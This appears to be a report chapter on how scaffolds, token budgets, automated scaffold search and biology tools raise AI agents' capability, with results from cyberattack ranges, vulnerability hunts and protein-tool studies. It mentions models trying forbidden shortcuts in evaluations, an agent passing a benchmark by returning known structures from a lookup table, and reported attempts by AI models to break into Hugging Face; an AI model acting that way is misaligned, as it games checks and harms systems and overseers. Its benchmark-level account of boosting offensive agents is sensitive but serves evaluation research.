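The division of work between a model and its scaffold can shift in either direction. A developer can train a model on records of its own scaffolded work, so that it can do some of that work without the scaffold. A developer can also have a strong model write the scaffold for a weaker one. Training on the records adds a little to a model's training compute, but a new scaffold adds none, even if a model trained with much more compute wrote it.

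### Training on records of scaffolded runs

A scaffolded run leaves a transcript of the model's calls and their results. If a developer fine-tunes the model on transcripts that ended in correct answers, the model learns to write out the whole process in one pass. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested how much of a scaffold's gain this fine-tuning preserves.

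Gai and colleagues' most realistic test used the open model Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The scaffold is a tree of calls to the model, in which the first calls each write a solution and later calls merge groups of solutions into new ones until one remains. The largest tree merges 64 solutions into 16, then 4, then 1, which takes 85 calls. It solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. When they trained the same model on the transcripts, its single-call accuracy levelled off near 36%. The trained model therefore kept about two fifths of the scaffold's gain while using one call instead of 85.

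More transcripts and longer training did not close the gap, and training more of the model's parameters added only 2.2 points. Switching to a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap. But that model was probably better at mathematics to begin with, so the result does not show how much of its performance came from training on the transcripts.

Gai and colleagues got cleaner evidence by training tiny models from scratch. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. When the scaffold backtracked from bad moves, a model the same size as the one inside it stayed well below the scaffolded system, even when trained on twenty times as many transcripts. The largest models overtook the scaffolded system. When the scaffold used A\*, a standard search method that keeps a queue of promising positions, the gap shrank from 65 points for the smallest model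 to 13 for the largest. No model closed the gap, although the largest had at least eight times as many parameters as the one inside the scaffold.

Longer reasoning can also replace a scaffold. In another experiment, Gai and colleagues trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to simplify. Versions that wrote out only the first few steps before answering did far worse than the same model in a scaffold that checked each step, but versions that wrote out 19 or all 20 steps matched the scaffolded model.

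The most useful transcripts can be too long to train on. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs. Its developers' scaffold raises its score on one benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. A single run of the scaffold produces about 1.5 million tokens, but the context window available for training holds 262,000. Gai and colleagues tried smaller branching trees of calls to this model and found no clear gain from five to seven calls. A tree of 40 calls brought a clear gain, but its transcripts were about 1.4 million tokens long.

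### Why a short chain of thought cannot replace a search

Gai and colleagues also prove that, for one problem, no amount of training can fully move a scaffold's gain into a certain class of models. The proof depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture.

The problem is to find out whether a map of N towns joined by one-way roads contains a route from town s to town t. The map is stored as a table with a 1 wherever a road leads directly from one town to another.

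With the scaffold, the model only has to look up one table entry at a time, which is very easy. The scaffold keeps a list of the towns reached so far, starting with s. It queries the model about roads from those towns to new ones, adds each new town it finds, and stops when there are no more. A route exists if t is on the final list. The scaffold checks each pair of towns at most once, so it needs no more than N² lookups, and its memory grows in proportion to N.

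Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole table. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but only a fixed number of operations can follow one another. Earlier research showed that, with limited numerical precision, such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by networks of simple logic gates in which a signal passes through a fixed number of gates, however long the input. The total number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

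**With a short chain of thought.** Writing a few intermediate steps does not take the model outside TC⁰. Suppose the input has length n and the model writes at most c × log₂(n) tokens from a vocabulary of k. The number of possible chains is then

k^(c × log₂ n) = n^(c × log₂ k)

Since c and k are constants, this is a fixed power of n. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore contain a separate part for every possible chain, check them all in parallel and accept if any valid chain ends in "yes".

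Deciding whether a map contains a route between two points is among the hardest problems in a class called NL. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it may guess at each step and only one sequence of guesses has to succeed. A simple fixed-depth circuit can turn any problem in NL into a question about whether such a route exists. If a model of the kind described could answer every such question correctly, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰. Most theorists believe, but have not proved, that some of NL lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such model can do what the scaffold does.

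The theorem applies only if the number of layers stays fixed as the maps grow, the chain of thought stays short, and the model is right on every map. The table for 1,000 towns has a million entries, and log₂ of a million is about 20, so "short" means a fixed multiple of 20 tokens. Current reasoning models often write thousands. If the chain can grow faster than log₂(n), the number of possible chains outgrows every fixed power of n and the proof no longer works. With a long enough chain, the model can write out the list of towns and carry out the search itself.

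A model whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length can also solve the problem. The theorem covers every fixed depth, so adding a fixed number of layers does not remove the limit, but it may let a model handle larger maps before it fails, which is usually what matters in practice. The theorem shows that being able to perform every step of a search does not guarantee being able to do the whole search at once. It does not predict any particular model's score, and it is not evidence that the Qwen model's 36% was the most it could reach.

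Large models working in long sessions are much less restricted. Brilliantov and colleagues studied how GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 worked on machine-learning competitions in a minimal scaffold with no built-in search procedure. The agents first tried ideas across the whole task, from preparing the data to training, and later concentrated on combining models to raise the score. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models as coding agents has replaced much of what engineers used to build into scaffolds, though they infer this from comparing existing models, not from a training experiment.

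### Strong models writing scaffolds for weak ones

Moving capability from a strong model into a weak model's scaffold requires no training. *AI4AI at Test-Time*, an August 2026 study by Qian and co-authors at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, tested this on four benchmarks of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. A builder model, working in an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code, received 195 questions with answers and wrote software of its own design to help GPT-5.4-mini answer such questions. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

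GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds that the builders wrote for it raised that score, to 76.3% on average. The best one, which GPT-5.5 wrote, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 averaged 61.9% without a scaffold, and GPT-5.4-mini with its best scaffold beat it on all four benchmarks. The table also includes a scaffold that people designed for this kind of question.

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | No scaffold | Best run | Human-designed scaffold | Answered by code alone (average) |
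|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | Whether someone noticed a change | 50% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Hi-ToM | What one person thinks another believes | 57% | 84% | 87% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | Goals and beliefs behind someone's actions | 41% | 89% | 98% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM | Goals and beliefs of several people | 47% | 92% | 96% | 36% |

The last column helps explain the gains. The builders found regular patterns in the questions and wrote ordinary programs to answer them without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, code alone answered 86% of the questions. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered every question and scored 87.9%. These scaffolds replaced GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning with a program more than they improved it. This hardly matters to anyone concerned with what the whole system can do, but it limits how far the result generalises, because many real tasks have no pattern that 195 examples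 would reveal.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 also favours the scaffolds, because GPT-5.4 answered from a plain prompt while the builders had labelled examples to work from. Some of the gain did not require a stronger builder. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 87.5% with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 and 68.1% with scaffolds it wrote itself, so its own scaffolds gave it about half the improvement.

The scaffolds failed most often where the builders could not turn the reasoning into rules. On Hi-ToM, the eight strongest scaffolds were almost always right about where an object was, but only 70% accurate on the most deeply nested questions, about what one person thinks another thinks a third believes, and so on. On MMToM-QA, they did worst at inferring a person's goal from ambiguous actions, scoring 68% on the hardest type of question. A single logical error in a program could change a benchmark score by tens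 of points, and average scores differed by up to 20 points between runs with the same builder and coding agent.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger model, gained less from these scaffolds. It averaged 76.1% without them, and almost all of its improvement came on BigToM. Its average score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of five builders and four benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.4-mini's never fell.

### Automated scaffold search

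A builder can also produce scaffolds in a long series, using each one's test results to design the next. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4o write complete agents as Python programs that ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4o consulted an archive of every earlier design and its score before proposing another.

After 30 rounds, the best design solved 53.4% of school mathematics problems, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven human designs. On doctoral-level science questions, the gain was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge those questions required, which no arrangement of calls could supply. A search cost about $300, or about $500 on the ARC logic puzzles, mostly for testing candidate designs. It needed only paid access to the models, not specialised chips.

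On ARC, GPT-3.5 scored 13.7% with the best design from the search, still below the 17.7% that GPT-4 scored with step-by-step reasoning alone. The designs also worked with models they were not made for. With one design, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best human design.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. In each of 80 rounds, the program chose an earlier version of the agent, OpenAI's o1 model examined one of that version's failures and proposed a change, and the agent edited its own code. The program then tested each new version and kept only those that could still edit code, about half of them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among other changes, it gained better editing commands and began making several attempts and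 choosing between them.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When the original agent, rather than its improved versions, designed every change, the score reached 39.0%. When the program always built on the latest version and kept no archive, the score reached only 23.0%. Some of the best agents descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents, and a search without an archive loses those versions.

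The 30-point gain is partly due to a weak starting agent, which could edit a file only by rewriting all of it. In a test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, the same model scores 52.8% on the full benchmark. The search therefore mostly produced improvements that a good simple scaffold already provides. Results also transferred unevenly. A scaffold that the agent developed with another model for Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the two Claude models' Polyglot scores by only about one point each.

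A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of the model calls as significant. Later methods try to get more from each test. *Meta-Harness* (2026) gives the designing agent the full code, logs and scores of all earlier candidates instead of summaries. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets the system rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes.

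The quality of the builder seems to matter more than the number of attempts. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that a cheaper builder could run more rounds but still produced worse scaffolds. In the Salesforce study, the number of test runs was almost unrelated to the final score. But giving Claude Opus 4.7 more time to reason while it wrote the scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 71.1% to 85.6%.

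Search sometimes fails to find a better scaffold. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash already solved 70.8% of a set of command-line tasks with its starting scaffold, and ten rounds of search did not improve on that. The study concludes that stronger models leave less room for improvement, but ten candidates on one benchmark are weak evidence for this. Reported gains can also be too high if the search uses the same tasks as the final test. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites work by Wang and co-authors that found only limited gains on tasks not used in the search.

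A higher score also doesn't always mean that a model can solve new kinds of problems. The small model that Kim and colleagues gave an improved scaffold had lost its lead over the larger model on LawBench by the eleventh attempt. With 64 attempts per question, it trailed the larger model on LawBench and on two other fixed question sets.

### What the transfer adds to training compute

Training on transcripts adds little to a model's total training compute. Suppose a developer trains the example model, which has 100 billion active parameters, on 10,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each. One pass over these billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the model's original training compute.

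A scaffold search can use a similar amount of compute without adding to the total. If the example model tested 80 scaffolds on 60 tasks each, at a million tokens per task, it would use about 10^21 FLOP. If a model of the same size used 10 million tokens to write a single scaffold, it would need only 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

The builder's training compute does not count towards the weaker model's total either. Suppose a builder trained with 10^26 FLOP writes a scaffold for a model trained with 10^24. The weaker model's total remains 10^24, well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, even if the scaffold lets it outperform models above the threshold on some task. The weaker model's developer needs only access to the builder or a copy of the scaffold's code, which keeps working if that access ends.

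This route works best when the strong model can write its method as a program and test it against known answers. If the weak model still has to do the difficult reasoning itself, its own training still limits the result.

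## Scaffolds and token budgets in cyberattack tests

In cyberattack tests, software can usually tell immediately whether an attack worked. Methods that rely on a good checker, such as repeated attempts and automated scaffold search, should therefore work well on these tests. Governments also consider cyberattack one of the most dangerous AI capabilities, so testers have measured it often.

### Flags and simulated networks

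Most of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format from security competitions. The agent gets a short description and often some files, and has to exploit a deliberate weakness to reach hidden text called the flag. In one task from a competition for high school students, the agent gets an encrypted text and has to break the encryption. For each task, a program compares the submitted flag with the correct one, and a guess is almost never right.

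A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to chain many attack steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and software records how far it gets.

An agent can capture a flag without using the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution, so AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores.

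### A better scaffold and a larger budget

AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading 2025 model to see what a scaffold adds. It changed the command-line tool, the instructions and the way the agent organised long tasks. The same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI does not make clear whether it tested the scaffold on separate tasks from those it used for tuning, so part of the gain may come from fitting the scaffold to the tasks.

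The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. After two weeks of software work, a token limit meant to keep the agent below that rate would therefore have to be about an eighth as large.

Larger token budgets also help agents solve more tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security firm Irregular gave agents 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and another 25 points at the same rate would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

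A 50-million-token attempt cost about $10 on average, so the price would stop few attackers. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older models did. Both groups ran in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the difference came from the models, although AISI says it cannot precisely separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's.

### Time horizons under a token cap

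AISI deliberately leaves most of these gains out of its best-known trend line. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons as METR does, but for cyber tasks and at 80% reliability instead of 50%. Every model gets a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

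AISI says the token cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do, but keep the results comparable over time. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the cap. Without a cap, the models failed too rarely for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap may also make progress look slower than it is, because recent models benefit most from additional tokens.

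The ranges allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
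| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |

With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance. However, the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have missed this ability. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have kept rising.

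These range results also come from fairly plain agents. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original tests on the range used a standard ReAct loop with security tools and compaction. The published results compare models and budgets but do not measure how much a purpose-built scaffold would add.

### What an attacker gains for $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, and tasks from the high school competition, 54 for practice and 36 for the test. Four of the five methods they tried left the model's weights unchanged.

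| Method | Changes weights? | Compute, in H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Try each task again | No | 8 hours buy up to 33 attempts per task |
| Allow more steps per attempt | No | 2.5 hours, after which further steps stop helping |
| Have the model revise the task prompt after each failure | No | 8 hours buy up to 15 revisions |
| Have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow | No | about 2 hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for the final test |
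| Fine-tune the model on its own successful runs | Yes | 7.1 hours, including 4.3 for the fine-tuning |

The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. Eight hours of compute, costing less than $36, raised that to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Revising the prompt, which needs only one extra model call per attempt, worked best. It beat simple repetition because the model could learn from its last failure.

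Retraining also worked, but it used most of the compute budget, leaving enough for at most three attempts per task. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 33 successful runs from the practice tasks. After five passes over that data, the model did better on the test tasks however many attempts it had. After ten passes, its answers were less varied, so additional attempts helped less.

Of the five methods, only fine-tuning would add to the model's training compute. At half the chip's peak speed, 4.3 hours of fine-tuning uses about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

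The 40% figure compares one attempt by the original agent with the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, so part of the gain comes from trying again. Each test task is worth almost three percentage points, and Wei and colleagues chose the best setting for each method using results on those same tasks. However, they used simple methods and a tiny budget, and a real attacker could use web search, a stronger model or human advice.

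### Small models and the Mythos findings

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to the model and reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD. Whether small, freely available models could have found the same flaw soon became a test of how much the scaffold matters.

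*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells AI security work and has no connection with AISI. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, with some context about where its input came from. All eight found the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort told the models where to look, which made the task much easier than finding one bad function among millions of lines of code. Fort acknowledged this limit. In a follow-up test, he gave six of the models a corrected version of the function, and three of them still reported a flaw in every run. Such false alarms would make a model of little use for searching a whole operating system.

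*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured how much the narrowing helped. Semgrep asked five models to find the flaw in the whole file, eight times each. Only 2 of the 40 runs, both with GPT-5.4, named the right function as the main problem. When Semgrep supplied only the function, the three closed models recognised the flaw in all 24 runs. However, one of those three missed a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, every time, even when given only the function.

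In *System Over Model*, Fort replied with a scaffold that does the narrowing itself. The scaffold, a program of about 1,700 lines, goes through every file in a codebase. For each file, a model writes a short security briefing, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs. The 3.6-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-20B, found it in two of three. It also correctly cleared the corrected file all three times, although it had failed that test in every run without the scaffold.

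The comparison with Semgrep is suggestive but inexact. Semgrep required the flaw to be the model's main finding, whereas Fort's scaffold can list many findings. Fort also knew what kind of flaw he was looking for, and the instructions favour that kind.

A search of new code is less open to that objection. Fort ran the scaffold over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and several were real flaws, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the experiments together cost under $100. But people and other AI tools did the last round of sorting. Fort also expects the scaffold would miss most of the 15 flaws his company had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

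In the best independent check, *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who blogs as clearbluejar ran Fort's scaffold with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. At first, neither model included the known flaw in its final list. When the runs were repeated on the faulty file, Gemma 4 31B spotted the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20B kept it through the review in 11 of 14. A single run can therefore be badly misleading about what a small model can find.

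False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings, and the only real defect among them was not the known flaw. clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut the list from 30 to 5, and when clearbluejar fed in the known flaw, the stage kept it all five times. Because clearbluejar designed the stage after reading those false alarms, it may work less well on other code. The whole project used 10.8 million tokens and cost about $12. For a model of Gemma's size, that is at most 7 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 22 minutes on one H100.

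*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a later and more elaborate scaffold, in which an orchestrator keeps a running log and decides which specialised agent to call next. The scaffold reproduced some of the published findings and used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to discover previously unknown flaws.

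### How far the tests separate model, scaffold and budget

Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding one, and the model seems to matter more at that step. In a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, leading US models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In his first test, Fort also found that no small model reproduced the most inventive step of the Mythos attack, though he gave the models no tools.

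TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. Three months earlier, no model, open or closed, was known to have done so. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on the same tests with the same token budgets and puts two other open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI thinks the true gap may be slightly smaller because it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' scaffolds.

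A larger budget does not reliably make up for a weaker model. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy around 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on the range as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the extra runs would not help if they all stalled at the same step.

Each of these studies changes only one or two of the three factors (model, scaffold and budget), and some don't separate the effects of the factors they change. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's scaffold and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's, so a difference between their scores could come from the model or the scaffold. The evidence shows that scaffolds and budgets each add substantial capability with the weights fixed, but not how much of a given score comes from the model, the scaffold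 or the budget.

### Undefended targets

None of AISI's ranges have active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The agent also starts inside the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

Defences could reduce the value of a larger budget in particular. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, from targets that remember earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks after several failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the defender to shut the attacker out with probability d. Even with an unlimited budget, the chance of ever succeeding is

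p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose each attempt at a cyberattack has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 30% chance of being detected, which ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until then has a 27% chance of success. Without a defender, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be 65%. A scaffold that raises the success rate per attempt to 20% would raise the 27% to 45%, so better scaffolds remain useful against a defended target even though repeated attempts lose much of their value. An attacker can also practise on a copy of the target first, and searching published code for flaws sets off no alarms.

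Nobody knows realistic values of p and d for current agents. AISI is building ranges with active defences to find out. There is also at least one real case. The Decoder reports that OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort, using open-weight models of its own.

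## Scientific software and automated laboratories operated by AI agents

The tools in the cyberattack tests mostly run ordinary software, but in biology a tool can itself be an AI model, trained on data that a language model has barely seen. An automated laboratory can also produce new measurements. Both give the agent abilities that aren't counted in the language model's compute, because they come from work done outside that model.

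### Biology models and their training compute

Biology models are trained on data such as the sequences and shapes of proteins. Structure predictors like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold take a protein's chain of amino acids and predict how it folds. ProteinMPNN does the reverse, proposing a chain that should fold into a given shape. Other tools predict the effects of mutations or suggest new drug-like molecules. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, cites a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biology tools released since 2019. Researchers use these tools to develop medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. Biosecurity experts worry about a minority of them, because a tool that improves a protein for a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

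Many of these tools took little compute to train. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an April 2026 article for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. At $4.50 an hour, $50,000 would rent an H100 for about 11,000 hours. Running at half its peak speed, the chip would perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, about 1/600 of the training compute of the example language model in the first section.

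The largest biology models are closer to the frontier in training compute. EvolutionaryScale reported training the largest version of ESM3, its 2024 protein model, with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for general-purpose models. Righetti and colleagues cite two- to fourfold annual growth in the training compute of leading biology models. At that rate, the largest would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold between early 2026 and late 2027, although a model that handles only proteins may not count as general-purpose.

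Compute is also a small part of what went into AlphaFold 2. The model learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists measured over several decades. That work cost about $12 billion by the GovAI estimate. An agent that calls AlphaFold benefits from this data and training while using almost no compute of its own. The example language model needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to read a result of 1,000 tokens, whether the result comes from a spreadsheet or from AlphaFold. Neither AlphaFold's training nor its data counts toward the language model's training compute.

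### Choosing and running a tool

Suppose a detergent company asks an agent for an enzyme that survives hotter water. The agent searches for suitable software, reads the documentation and picks a design tool. It converts the company's data into the tool's input format, runs the tool from the command line and gets back a file of candidate designs with scores. The agent then checks the file for obvious errors and gives the company a shortlist to test in the laboratory. The language model can do this without being able to predict how a protein folds, as long as it can choose the right tool, supply valid input and detect output that makes no sense.

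Lee and colleagues tested these skills separately in seven models from early 2026, four closed and three open-weight. To test tool choice, they wrote 61 questions and asked each one with and without a list of 53 tools. Each model had web search and answered each version three times. In 32 of the questions, the model had to name a tool for a given function, such as designing a protein. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these questions when they had the list.

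The other 29 questions described a biological goal that carried some risk, and scores on these mostly fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals caused part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse. The two sets cover different problems, so the second may be harder. The result is therefore weak evidence that models struggle to connect a tool to a real goal.

To test how well agents can run a tool, Lee and colleagues gave them the code of two published tools and up to four hours per attempt. One task was to reproduce scores from a paper on predicting the effects of mutations, after the researchers removed the results tables. The other was to redesign a protein with a generative model. Each agent made ten attempts at every version of each task.

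Agents that accepted the tasks usually took a sensible approach, and many succeeded in most attempts. Their failures tended to come from a single mistake. One model often gave up because the computer had no graphics processor, although its instructions said it did not need one. Others submitted a protein of the wrong length. Lee and colleagues think that a person who checked the work and asked questions could prevent many of these failures, even without knowing the tool. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, and on one protein it made results worse. The agents' main weakness was handling data, a software skill that developers are improving for other reasons.

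Two of the strongest closed models refused most of the tasks involving risky material, while the open-weight models refused far less often. The RAND study describes such refusals as a brittle defence. The study also set a low bar for success, scoring whether an agent used the tool properly. It included no laboratory work, so it is no evidence that any of the designs would function.

### Agents compared with biologists

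*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human experts on three tasks that involve both biology and programming. The team, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran eight models ten times on each task. The experts had a doctorate in biology or similar experience, and at least two years of practice with Python. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

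| Task | Experts (mean) | Models (range of means) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan pieces of DNA that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers run | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Program a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The second row covers only four models because three others refused every time and another refused in more than 90% of cases. Models scored lower on this task than on the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the lack of any published method for the task, whereas manuals and papers cover the other two well.

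The measured gap between models and experts probably overstates the models' lead. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the averages, so the scores measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. On the first task, three models refused more than half the time. The experts also had to solve everything by writing code, although a biologist would normally plan DNA pieces with a dedicated design program. Some experts lost points through programming errors, so part of the models' lead comes from programming skill.

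Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, webcam photographs of the robot and a list of where the materials were. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program did not compile, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model typically fixed the fault in one try. The robot then ran the program without further changes. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the intended DNA.

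The model did better here than in simulation, where it had not always checked its own work. With the real robot's software, the model had to keep correcting its program until the program ran. But the experiment was easy, since the kit came with standard test DNA and a well-documented procedure.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Some developers publish a paper about a biology tool but keep the code and weights private, either to sell access or to prevent misuse. This works only if outsiders cannot easily build the tool themselves. AISI and SecureBio tested that assumption in October 2026 in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which asked coding agents to recreate parts of three tools without internet access. Each agent received the training data, either the abstract or the full text of the paper, and 12 hours on one modest graphics chip (an Nvidia A10). It could use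 any design, and a separate computer tested the finished tool on data the agent had never seen.

The three tools were a closed program for designing molecules, ProteinMPNN, and the more complex RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. The table gives the average score of three attempts with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure. The last row averages over all agents, with and without the full paper.

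| Model | Closed molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Cost per attempt | $13 | $19 | $31 |

An agent can score above 100% without having built a better tool, because the agents optimised for one measure while the original developers had to balance several. For the molecule designer, that measure was the share of outputs that are valid molecules, which is little evidence of whether any of them would be useful as a drug.

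No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol returned known structures from a lookup table instead of training a model. The best attempts with Claude Opus 5 reached about 60%, but almost all of their proteins lacked one of the two common structural patterns in natural proteins. The time limit may explain part of the failure. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the official training code for 12 hours on the same chip, RFdiffusion3 scored 0% and ProteinMPNN scored 89%.

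Withholding the full paper from the agents made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, they scored an average of 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the whole paper. They may have relied partly on memory, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public since 2022 and an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts. Memory is less likely to explain the results for the closed molecule designer, where the same check flagged 3 of 24 attempts.

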